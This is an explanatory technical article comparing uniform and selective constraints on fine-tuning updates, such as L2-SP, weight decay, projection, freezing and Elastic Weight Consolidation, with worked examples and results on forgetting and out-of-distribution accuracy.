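# Selective and Uniform Constraints in Fine-Tuning: Should All Parameters Be Held Near Their Pre-Trained Values, or Only Some?

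## What does it mean to constrain a fine-tuning update?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained at length on a large, general body of data, a stage called pre-training. For example, a translation firm might take a language model pre-trained on text from across the web and fine-tune it on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. Fine-tuning usually gives better results than training on the task data from scratch, but it can damage abilities the model already had if the new data don't exercise them.

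A common remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the model's weights from their pre-trained values. A uniform constraint applies this limit with the same strength to every weight at every step. A selective constraint applies it only to some weights, or only at some steps.

### How training moves the weights

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 50 layers, and the last one computes a score for each class of object. Each layer usually has several arrays of weights, called tensors.

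Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% has a higher loss on that example than a model that gives it 90%. The gradient is a list with one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. If a weight's gradient is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Gradient descent moves every weight against its gradient, and the learning rate α sets how far:

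θ ← θ − αg

θ stands for all the weights and g for the gradient. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. Training repeats this update thousands of times on small batches of examples, so g is always a noisy estimate.

Most fine-tuning uses a refined version of this step. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, so each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) adds a running average of the squared gradient and divides each weight's step by the square root of that average, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less, whatever the size of its gradients.

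### ID accuracy, OOD accuracy, forgetting and drift

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gets 98% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and 82% on STL, a different photo collection. Both figures are the same average score, computed over different distributions of test examples. The size of the shift between distributions varies a great deal, and CIFAR-10.1, for instance, is very close to CIFAR-10. An OOD figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which dataset it comes from.

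Forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of abilities the pre-trained model had. OOD accuracy usually concerns the new task under changed conditions, whereas forgetting can affect abilities outside that task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) give a small example. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available language model, for a formal Spanish translation, it used the polite "con usted". After ordinary fine-tuning on Spanish and English sentence pairs, the model answered the same request with the familiar "contigo".

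A forgetting score is incomplete on its own, since a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, therefore reports both retention, the performance on the old task, and acquisition, the performance on the new one. A lower retention score does not prove that the model has lost the ability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the suppression of a behaviour in a model's outputs from the erosion of the internal representations behind it. Benchmark scores detect the suppression but may not show that the representations remain.

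Drift is the distance between the fine-tuned weights, θ, and the pre-trained weights, θ0. It is usually measured with the L2 norm, ‖θ − θ0‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. If two weights move by 0.03 and 0.04 and nothing else moves, the drift is 0.05. Luo and colleagues divide drift by the magnitude of θ0, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Forgetting is a change in the model's behaviour, so experiments are needed to show how closely it follows drift.

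Because Adam's step size is nearly fixed, we can roughly estimate how far a weight drifts. If every step moves the weight in the same direction, t steps move it about αt, where α is the learning rate, as Luo and colleagues point out. If the direction of each step is random, the distance is only about α√t. At a learning rate of 0.0001 over 10,000 steps, these distances are about 1 and 0.01. Random drift also keeps growing, so a model can continue to drift after it has learned everything it can from the new data.

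### Pulling toward zero and pulling toward the start

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − αg

where λ is the fraction of each weight that one step removes. In the now standard optimizer AdamW, which is Adam with this kind of decay, the fraction is usually λα instead, and work on fine-tuning mostly follows that convention. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common λ. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step then removes one millionth of a weight, and 10,000 steps remove about 1%.

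For a network that starts from random numbers, zero is a sensible target, since small weights help to prevent overfitting. For a pre-trained network it is an odd one. A weight that pre-training left at 0.80 slides toward zero even when the new task gives it no reason to move, so weight decay itself produces drift. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, kept the penalty and changed its target. Their L2-SP (SP for starting point) minimises

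L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task. The gradient of the added term is λ(θ − θ0), so its pull grows in proportion to the distance from the start. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, split one step of training on this sum into two moves, first the task and then the pull:

θ′ = θ − αg

θ ← θ′ − λα(θ′ − θ0)

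The second line is the same as θ ← (1 − λα)θ′ + λαθ0, a weighted average of the weights after the task step and the pre-trained weights. Each step therefore moves the weights a fraction λα of the way back to θ0. Suppose a weight has a pre-trained value of 0.80, the task step has taken it to 0.90, and λα is 0.1 (far larger than usual, to make the arithmetic easy to follow). The constraint then moves it back to 0.89. At λα = 0 there is no constraint, and at λα = 1 every step ends back at θ0. Setting θ0 to zero gives weight decay again.

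Strictly, the gradient of the penalty uses the distance before the task step, while the second line uses the distance after it. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) show in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* that the two-move version multiplies the task step by 1 − λα, a negligible change at normal settings.

With Adam, it matters more whether the pull is part of the loss or applied after the step. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides its gradient, like the rest of the gradient, by each weight's typical gradient size. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that, with ordinary weight decay, this gives weights with large gradients a weaker pull than the others, and the same reasoning applies to a pull toward θ0. A single λ in the loss therefore doesn't constrain all weights uniformly. Applying the pull after Adam's step, as Tian and colleagues do, moves every weight back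 by the same fraction of its distance from θ0.

Some weights have no pre-trained values to stay near. A network pre-trained on a thousand classes of object needs a new, randomly initialized last layer before it can sort dogs into 120 breeds. Li and colleagues pull that layer's weights toward zero and the rest toward their pre-trained values, θ0, with a separate penalty strength for each group.

### Projection, freezing and low rank

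L2-SP penalizes a weight's distance from its pre-trained value but sets no maximum on that distance. Under plain gradient descent, a weight with a steady loss gradient g settles where the penalty's gradient cancels g, at a distance of |g|/λ, so doubling g doubles the distance.

Projection does set a maximum. Someone chooses a radius γ, and whenever a step takes the weights outside the ball of that radius around θ0, the rule puts them back on its surface:

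θ ← θ0 + (θ′ − θ0) / max(1, ‖θ′ − θ0‖/γ)

With γ at 0.5, projection leaves a drift of 0.3 unchanged and halves a drift of 1.0. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, prefer this to a penalty because the limit holds whatever the optimizer does. They give each layer its own radius and also try a different distance, based on the row of a weight matrix that has changed most. Tian and colleagues show that projection is nonetheless equivalent to an L2-SP pull whose fraction λα is zero inside the ball and, outside it, exactly large enough to bring the weights back to the surface.

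Freezing keeps chosen weights at θ0, in effect giving them a radius of zero, and trains the others. Kumar and colleagues study the extreme case, linear probing, which freezes everything except the last layer. Li and colleagues test an intermediate method that penalizes the absolute changes instead of the squared ones, which tends to leave some weights exactly at their starting values while others move.

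Aguilar points out that freezing a neuron's weights does not fix what it computes, because the neuron's inputs come from other parts of the network and change if those parts keep training. In a transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, nearly every neuron reads from one shared running representation to which all the earlier layers add. Protecting an old computation there would mean controlling the neuron's inputs as well as its weights.

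The last form limits the shape of the change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. The addition can change a layer in only a few independent directions, but this restriction doesn't limit how large the change can be in those directions.

### The unit, the time and the information

Freezing has to be selective, since freezing every parameter would leave nothing to train. Penalties and projections can be uniform or selective. A selection rule is the test that decides which parameters a method constrains and when. It involves three choices: what unit to select, when to select, and what information to use.

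A constraint can be applied to single weights, tensors or whole layers. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) works on single weights, scaling each one's pull toward θ0 by an estimate of how much earlier abilities depend on it. Selective Projection Decay (SPD), from Tian and colleagues, applies its pull tensor by tensor, and only when a gradient test triggers it. (Their paper speaks of layers, but Scholz and colleagues describe the test as one per parameter tensor.) Freezing the bottom few layers of a network constrains whole layers. Li and colleagues try the channels of an image network, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, set the strength for whole modules of a robot-control model, such as its vision encoders. A finer unit can follow the network's structure more closely, but it needs far more scores, each estimated from less evidence. Aguilar warns that freezing a given share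 of single weights restricts training differently from freezing the same share of whole neurons, so comparisons at "the same budget" need care.

A rule can select weights before training or during it. A rule that selects beforehand scores the weights of the pre-trained model once and keeps the result, which takes little compute and is easy to inspect. But the scores can become outdated, because a weight's importance depends on the weights around it, many of which change during training. A rule that selects during training can follow these changes. SPD repeats its test at every step, and *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks how a measure of the weights' influence changes over the run to decide when to freeze each group. The method of Huang and colleagues falls between the two. Its constraints loosen during training, at different rates for different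 modules, but on a schedule fixed in advance.

The information can come from the new task's gradients or from data on the old abilities. Training computes the new task's gradients anyway, so a rule that uses them, as SPD does, needs no extra data. These gradients measure how the new loss responds to each weight. They don't directly measure the old abilities, so the rule can protect those abilities only indirectly, by keeping weights close to θ0.

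Data on the old abilities allow a more direct estimate. EWC runs the pre-trained model on such data and computes the Fisher information of each weight, which is essentially the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model assigns to its outputs. A high value means that a small change to the weight would alter those outputs a lot. Aguilar proposes a score that takes less compute and needs no gradients. It uses one pass over unlabelled text to record how strong each weight's input is and how much later parts of the network amplify the result. A few rules use no measurements. Freezing the bottom layers, for example, rests on a general belief about what those layers do.

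Scholz and colleagues sort methods by their anchor, the reference signal that indicates what a method should preserve. They class EWC with the methods anchored to auxiliary data because those data determine how strongly it pulls each weight toward θ0, although its formula alone would place it with L2-SP, which also pulls the weights toward θ0. They add that the data limit what such a method can retain. For example, an importance estimate made only from arithmetic problems may leave the weights a model uses for French unprotected.

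## Why hold a model near its pre-trained weights, and why not hold every weight equally?

Holding a model near θ0 limits how much its weights can change to learn the new task, so it is worthwhile only if free movement does damage. Researchers have found several ways that it does, and whether the same strength of constraint suits every weight depends on the kind of damage.

### How a new output layer damages good features

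In an image classifier, the layers before the final one turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, which the final layer, or head, uses to score the classes. Kumar and colleagues showed that training a new, randomly initialized head together with the pre-trained layers can distort those features.

A small network shows how fine-tuning can damage a good pre-trained feature. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a head v that multiplies the feature. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pre-training has found the perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head starts at 0 and should end at 1. If x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example, b₂ never moves, because its gradient is proportional to x₂. Meanwhile, b₁ and v grow together until their product is 1, and with small steps they stop at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The network now gets every fine-tuning example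 right, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. With b₁ and b₂ frozen, v would have reached 1 and every answer would be right.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data but stay the same for other inputs, and no single head suits both. For two-layer linear networks with perfect pre-trained features, they proved that a fully fine-tuned model has some OOD error throughout training if the OOD inputs vary in directions that the fine-tuning data lack, so stopping early can't remove it. Their lower bound on the error grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one.

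This suggests a remedy they call LP-FT, which first trains only the head (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. They compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, including DomainNet, where the model trains on sketches and the OOD test uses photos, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy, DomainNet | OOD accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 |
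|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. It lost on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the data the model was fine-tuned on. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the best stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

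They also measured the distortion directly on Living-17, a set of animal pictures. Full fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, though the measured gap is small. LP-FT moved both by nearly 20 times less. It doesn't constrain the weights in its second stage, but the head is already close to right by then, so the other layers change little.

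Linear probing before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) may protect pre-trained features only temporarily. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a small network that already has 20 useful features and must learn a 21st from 4,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Linear probing can't create the missing feature, so the best head it finds compensates by giving the 20 old features slightly wrong weights. Full fine-tuning then changes the head again, and the features change with it. In the experiments, LP-FT distorted the old features about as much as plain fine-tuning did, only later.

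L2-SP did much better, with little distortion and some of the lowest test losses, but Boursier and Flammarion applied the penalty only to the hidden layer, which holds the pre-trained features. When they penalised all the parameters, performance was substantially worse. The head of this network has to change to use the new feature, so it makes sense that constraining it hurts performance. The result clearly favours a selective constraint, though in a toy problem where they knew in advance which weights held the old knowledge. They add that a penalty on the hidden layer can also hinder learning if the new task needs small changes to the old features.

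### How far the outputs can change

Another argument for limiting drift uses the Lipschitz constant. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. A low constant means small disturbances to the input have small effects on the output, so the constant is a common measure of robustness.

For a single linear layer, changing the weights from W0 to W changes the output for an input x by (W − W0)x. The length of this change is at most ‖W − W0‖ times the length of x. With a drift of 0.05 and an input of length 10, the output can move by at most 0.5. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) applies the idea to a whole model by looking at the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained outputs:

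Δh(x) = h_f(x) − h_0(x)

If the pre-trained model has constant L₀ and the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained models has constant L_d, the fine-tuned model's constant is at most L₀ + L_d. Pre-training fixes L₀, so fine-tuning can only control L_d, and keeping the weights close to θ0 keeps L_d small. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) makes the same argument for fully fine-tuned language models.

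Gouk and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. Their theorem limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. With high probability the gap is at most a small constant term plus something proportional to

(Σ D_j/B_j) × (Π 2B_j) / √m

Here D_j is the farthest that layer j may move from its pre-trained values, B_j is a cap on the size of the layer's weights, and m is the number of fine-tuning examples. The sum and the product run over all layers. Halving every D_j halves this expression, and so does using four times as much data. The theorem therefore supports a tight constraint most strongly when data are scarce. The bound applies to new examples from the fine-tuning distribution, so it doesn't directly address OOD accuracy or forgetting.

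The formula's values are far too large to guarantee anything, as Gouk and colleagues acknowledge. In a 50-layer network with every B_j at 1, the product alone exceeds 10¹⁵. They use the theorem as a guide to what a training method should limit, and their experiments partly support it. A ResNet-101 identifying aircraft models scored 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 60.2% with an L2-SP penalty and 69.6% with projection using the same L2 distance. On Caltech, a general set of object photos, the penalty slightly outperformed projection, at 79.9% against 78.5%.

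Their separate radius for each layer also lets some layers move farther than others. They suggest that if a network trained on photos has to recognise the same objects in paintings, the early layers might need more room than the later ones. So although they argue for staying near θ0, they don't assume that all layers should stay equally near.

The Lipschitz argument has a more basic limit, since it bounds how much the outputs can change but does not distinguish improvements from harmful changes. Old abilities can also be protected without keeping any weight near its starting value. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in what the model does on its pre-training data, and reduces it by training on such data alongside the new task. The model can generate this data itself. The method needs a model with enough capacity for both the old abilities and the new task,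 and most of the experiments used small models, with at most 46 million parameters.

### How random drift erodes old knowledge

Fine-tuning can also damage a model when the new data contain nothing new to learn. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sentence starts as a single root symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four levels the sentence has 16 symbols. Every level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each can expand into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms.

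In one experiment, a transformer with 12.6 million weights was trained for a million steps to predict the next symbol, then fine-tuned on sentences that used only three of the six synonyms for each symbol. To fit these data, the model only has to stop producing the other three synonyms. It doesn't have to forget what they mean.

Luo and colleagues tracked how often the model's own sentences contained deleted synonyms and whether the model could still interpret them. To test interpretation, they replaced a pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and measured how similar the model's internal state remained. The share of deleted synonyms in the output fell quickly from half to almost zero. Replacing a pair this way barely changed the internal state for orders of magnitude more steps, and during this time the model still made good predictions after sentences that contained deleted synonyms.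 It lost the ability to interpret them only much later.

The fast change follows the average gradient, starting at the lowest level of the grammar and moving up. Each level takes longer than the one below by a factor equal to the square root of the number of synonyms kept, or about 1.7 when three are kept. Luo and colleagues derive this pattern from the size of the first gradient step, but note that the derivation is strictly justified only for the lowest level.

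The slow change comes from noise due to the random choice of examples in each batch. The earlier estimates of αt and α√t imply that the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/α when the steps all point the same way and to 1/α² when their directions are random. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the first kind of change three times faster and the second nine times faster. When Luo and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, the suppression of deleted synonyms followed the first pattern and the loss of the internal representations followed the second.

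They confirmed the cause with a modified loss that ignores a wrong symbol once its score is far enough below the top score, so the average gradient pushing deleted synonyms down eventually vanishes. The model did stop suppressing the synonyms once they reached a small remaining rate, but its internal representations decayed on the same schedule as before, which showed that the noise alone was enough to cause the decay.

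They then tested a pull toward θ0 and weight decay, each applied after Adam's step with the same strength λ for every weight matrix. Neither changed how fast the model stopped producing deleted synonyms. The pull toward θ0 limited the drift. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a stronger one prevented it for the entire run, which lasted up to ten million steps. Weight decay pulled the weights toward zero over about 1/(αλ) steps. When this was shorter than the time the noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared earlier.

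The pull toward θ0 works so well here because it limits random drift. In a rough calculation where each random step also removes a fraction αλ of the distance from θ0, the drift levels off at about √(α/2λ) instead of growing without limit. With α at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, a weight ends up about 0.02 from its starting value, compared with about 0.3 after ten million steps without the pull.

This is good evidence for a uniform constraint, but the task hardly needs the weights to move. Luo and colleagues observe that stopping the model from producing the deleted synonyms takes only a small displacement from θ0, which the gradient easily maintains against the pull. The experiment therefore can't show how much a uniform pull hinders learning when there is a lot to learn. They also ran a version in which one level of the grammar got new rules, and the model took much longer because it had to relearn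 that level and the ones above it, but they didn't try the pull in that version.

The same two stages appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that mix English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. Its representations of French deteriorated after about step 100, when it became less able to distinguish a real French sentence from the same words in random order. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model's French recovered almost at once. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took far longer, nearly as long as for a model that had only seen English. Results were similar for English and Turkish.

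The evidence is thinner in larger models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder (a code-writing model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) to use a single formatting style produced a similar separation only in some cases. The tests of the pull toward θ0 all used the artificial grammar, so we don't know how well it would protect a real language. The bilingual result makes this question pressing, because many fine-tuning runs last thousands of steps.

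### The case against one strength for every weight

The argument against a uniform penalty starts with a practical problem in L2-SP. Tian and colleagues found that a large λ keeps every layer from moving much and leads to a poor fit, while a small λ doesn't restrain the model enough. They suspected the cause was applying the penalty to all parameters at all times, since earlier work had shown that changing a few layers is often enough to fit a new task. If so, the other layers could stay close to θ0 with little loss of fit.

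Curvature gives this a more precise form. The curvature of a loss in some direction measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights move that way. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) approximates the effect of a weight change Δw on the loss for an old ability as

l(w + Δw) ≈ l(w) + ∇l·Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H holds the curvatures. If the pre-trained model is already close to its best at the old ability, the gradient ∇l is near zero and the last term does most of the damage. Suppose two weights both move by 0.1, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 for one and 1 for the other. The first move raises the old loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. The drift is the same in both cases, and L2-SP charges the same for it.

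The method in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* therefore penalises change only in the directions that each pre-trained weight matrix amplifies most. Tests on three language models suggest that these directions overlap with the sensitive ones. The top 5% of a matrix's directions, measured as a share of the full block, accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients. The number of protected directions can be set anywhere from none, which is ordinary fine-tuning, to all, which makes the penalty L2-SP. Performance held up across a broad middle range, but protecting too many directions limited what the model could learn.

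EWC also tries to estimate this sensitivity with its importance weights, but one comparison suggests that the gain over a uniform penalty can be modest. *PRISM* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measuring how much the model's loss changed on five other benchmarks. Over three runs each, the average change was 0.815 with no penalty, 0.763 with L2-SP and 0.751 with EWC. The gap between L2-SP and EWC is smaller than the variation between runs. Both models learned the new task about equally well, so neither got its result by learning less.

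### A worked example

The old loss determines how much harm a given move does, but the new loss determines how far each weight moves in the first place. Take one direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature h and reaches its minimum at a distance of 1 from θ0. With an L2-SP penalty of strength λ, the total for a move of size d is

(h/2)(d − 1)² + (λ/2)d²

Its slope is h(d − 1) + λd, which is zero at

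d = h/(h + λ)

A steep direction, with a large h, keeps most of its movement, and a shallow one gets pulled back toward θ0.

Suppose there are two such directions that don't affect each other. Moving along one helps on new data. Moving along the other makes the model rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the fine-tuning data but fails elsewhere, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. The useful direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the shortcut direction has a curvature of 1. A uniform λ of 0.1 then leaves 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 of the useful change and 1/1.1 = 0.91 of the shortcut change, so it shrinks the useful change more. A penalty of 9 on the shortcut direction alone leaves all of the useful change and 1/10 = 0.1 of the shortcut change.

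If we swap the curvatures, the same uniform penalty keeps 0.91 of the useful change and 0.5 of the shortcut, so it favours the useful direction without any selection.

The next table adds a simple test loss for new conditions, where the ideal model makes the whole useful change and takes none of the shortcut. The loss is half the squared shortfall in the useful change plus half the square of the remaining shortcut.

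| Penalty | Shortcut steeper: useful change kept | Shortcut steeper: shortcut kept | Shortcut steeper: test loss | Useful steeper: useful change kept | Useful steeper: shortcut kept | Useful steeper: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 on both | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.32 on both | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
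| 9 on the shortcut only | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 9 on the useful direction only | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

When the shortcut is steeper than the useful direction, a moderate uniform penalty is worse than none, and even the best uniform λ reduces the test loss only from 0.50 to about 0.49. When the useful direction is steeper, a well-chosen uniform penalty removes almost 90% of the test loss, and perfect selection improves on it only slightly. A selective penalty on the wrong direction is the worst option in both cases.

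Models with nearly the same total drift can have very different test losses. When the shortcut is steeper, a uniform penalty of 0.1 gives a drift of 1.04 and a test loss of 0.54, while a penalty on the shortcut alone gives a drift of 1.00 and a test loss of 0.01. Tian and colleagues check for a similar effect in real networks by comparing L2-SP with SPD at matched drift.

The example simplifies real training by assuming that the penalty is part of the loss and that the optimizer finds the minimum. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, so if the pull toward the pre-trained weights is applied after Adam's step, a steep direction has a less clear advantage. The example also gives each direction its own penalty, but in a network the useful change and the shortcut may depend on the same weights. A rule that works on whole tensors would then have to constrain both or neither.

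### When curvature misleads

In linear regression, the curvature for a weight is the average square of its input. If a cue has a value of 1 in every training example, its weight has a curvature of 1. If the cue appears in only a tenth of the examples, the curvature is 0.1. So a uniform penalty goes wrong when the misleading cue is common in the fine-tuning data and the useful one is rare. This is likely in a small dataset from a single source. If every cow photo comes from the same farm, the farm is in all of them, while some features that identify cows anywhere may be visible in only a few.

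Uniform penalties do much better against changes that the new task doesn't reward. If the fine-tuning loss is flat in some direction, h is zero and so is h/(h + λ), so any constant pull eventually brings the weight back to θ0. Luo and colleagues created this situation, with random noise moving the weights and no gradient resisting the pull. Penalizing only some weights has little benefit there, except that it might let the model learn more freely elsewhere.

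To be worth using, a selection rule has to help in the first situation. This is difficult because, on the fine-tuning data, the shortcut lowers the loss as reliably as the useful change does, and in the example it does so faster. Gradients from those data can show that moving a weight doesn't lower the loss, but they can't show that a change that does lower it will fail under other conditions. The case for selection therefore depends on how often the harmful changes are the ones that lower the loss fastest, and on whether the rule has other evidence, such as data on the model's earlier abilities, to distinguish them from the useful ones.

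## Can the parameters to constrain be chosen before training?

Rules that choose which parameters to constrain before fine-tuning starts can be soft or hard. Soft rules pull every weight toward θ0, some more strongly than others, while hard rules freeze most of the network and leave the rest unconstrained.

### A separate spring for each weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Their method, EWC, trains on a new task by minimising

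L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

θ0 is the vector of weights after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives L2-SP.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The log-probability of the weights given both tasks' data is, up to a constant, the log-probability of the new data given the weights plus the log-probability of the weights given the old data. The first term is −L(θ). Nobody can compute the second exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the distribution with a Gaussian centred on θ0, with a separate width for each weight. The log of a Gaussian is a quadratic, which becomes the penalty. A weight with high Fisher information gets a narrow Gaussian, and so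 a larger penalty for moving away from θ0.

To estimate the Fisher information of a classifier, Li and colleagues run the pre-trained model on m inputs x from its original training data and compute

Fᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ Σₖ fₖ(x) (∂ log fₖ(x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where fₖ(x) is the probability the model gives to class k. The model's own probabilities weight the classes, so the old data need no labels. Near a minimum of the old loss, F equals the loss's curvature. Computing it takes only gradients, and it is never negative, so the penalty never pushes a weight away from θ0. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a million weights means a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal and so ignores how weights interact.

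The Fisher information describes the effect of small changes to a weight well, but it can badly underestimate the effect of large ones. For example, a classifier with a single weight θ might give the right class a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), in which case F = p(1 − p)x². If x is 0 in all the old data, F is 0 and the weight is free to move. If x is 1 and p is 0.5, F is 0.25. With x still at 1, raising θ to 4.6 brings p to about 0.99 and F down to about 0.01, although the prediction depends entirely on this weight. Resetting the weight to 0 would then raise the old loss by about 0.64 on average, but with λ at 1 the penalty is only 0.10.

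Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so Fisher information does help identify the important weights. But noise added only where the Fisher information implied it would have no effect did just as much damage as the first kind. The researchers concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

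Their best-known experiment uses the MNIST handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed random order, and a network with two hidden layers of 400 units learns the tasks in turn. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. A uniform pull toward θ0 protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, though EWC also slowed learning slightly. On ten Atari games in sequence, an agent with ordinary training never learned to play more than one. EWC agents learned several, though they scored below ten networks that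 each learned a single game.

Tasks made by shuffling pixels suit EWC unusually well. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled nearly the whole image, the tasks' Fisher estimates overlapped little in the early layers, so the new task could use weights the old one hardly needed. A uniform constraint would restrict those weights too, with little benefit to the old task. Fine-tuning usually keeps the same kind of input, so the old and new tasks are likely to share many more weights.

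### A test in which the uniform pull did as well

Li and colleagues compared uniform and weighted penalties in ordinary fine-tuning. They started from a 101-layer image network pre-trained on either ImageNet (object photos) or Places 365 (scenes). The new tasks were to classify indoor scenes, dog breeds and the general objects in Caltech 256, with 30 to 100 training images per class. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation on the new task and averaged results over five runs. They also restored each fine-tuned model's original output layer and measured how much accuracy it had lost on its pre-training task. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 54.7% on Places 365 and 76.7% on ImageNet.

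| New task | New-task accuracy: weight decay | New-task accuracy: L2-SP | New-task accuracy: Fisher-weighted | Points lost on old task: weight decay | Points lost on old task: L2-SP | Points lost on old task: Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
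| Caltech, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The Fisher weights made no real difference to accuracy on the new task. They reduced forgetting by only 0.4 to 0.6 points beyond the 9 to 19 that L2-SP had already saved. The gap between EWC and L2-SP was similarly small in *PRISM*'s language-model test. Because Li and colleagues tuned each penalty for the new task, their old-task results don't show how well either method could retain the old task if tuned for that.

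They also tested an L1 penalty on absolute changes, which can leave single weights exactly at θ0. For each channel of the network, a group-lasso version penalizes the Euclidean norm of the change in all the weights that feed it, multiplied by the square root of their number, so that whole channels tend to stay at their pre-trained values. Both did rather poorly, and in one case worse than ordinary weight decay. Li and colleagues blame the optimizer, because these penalties have a kink at θ0, where training starts, and gradient descent handles kinks badly. They smoothed the kinks, but some instability remained. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether leaving some weights alone is a good idea.

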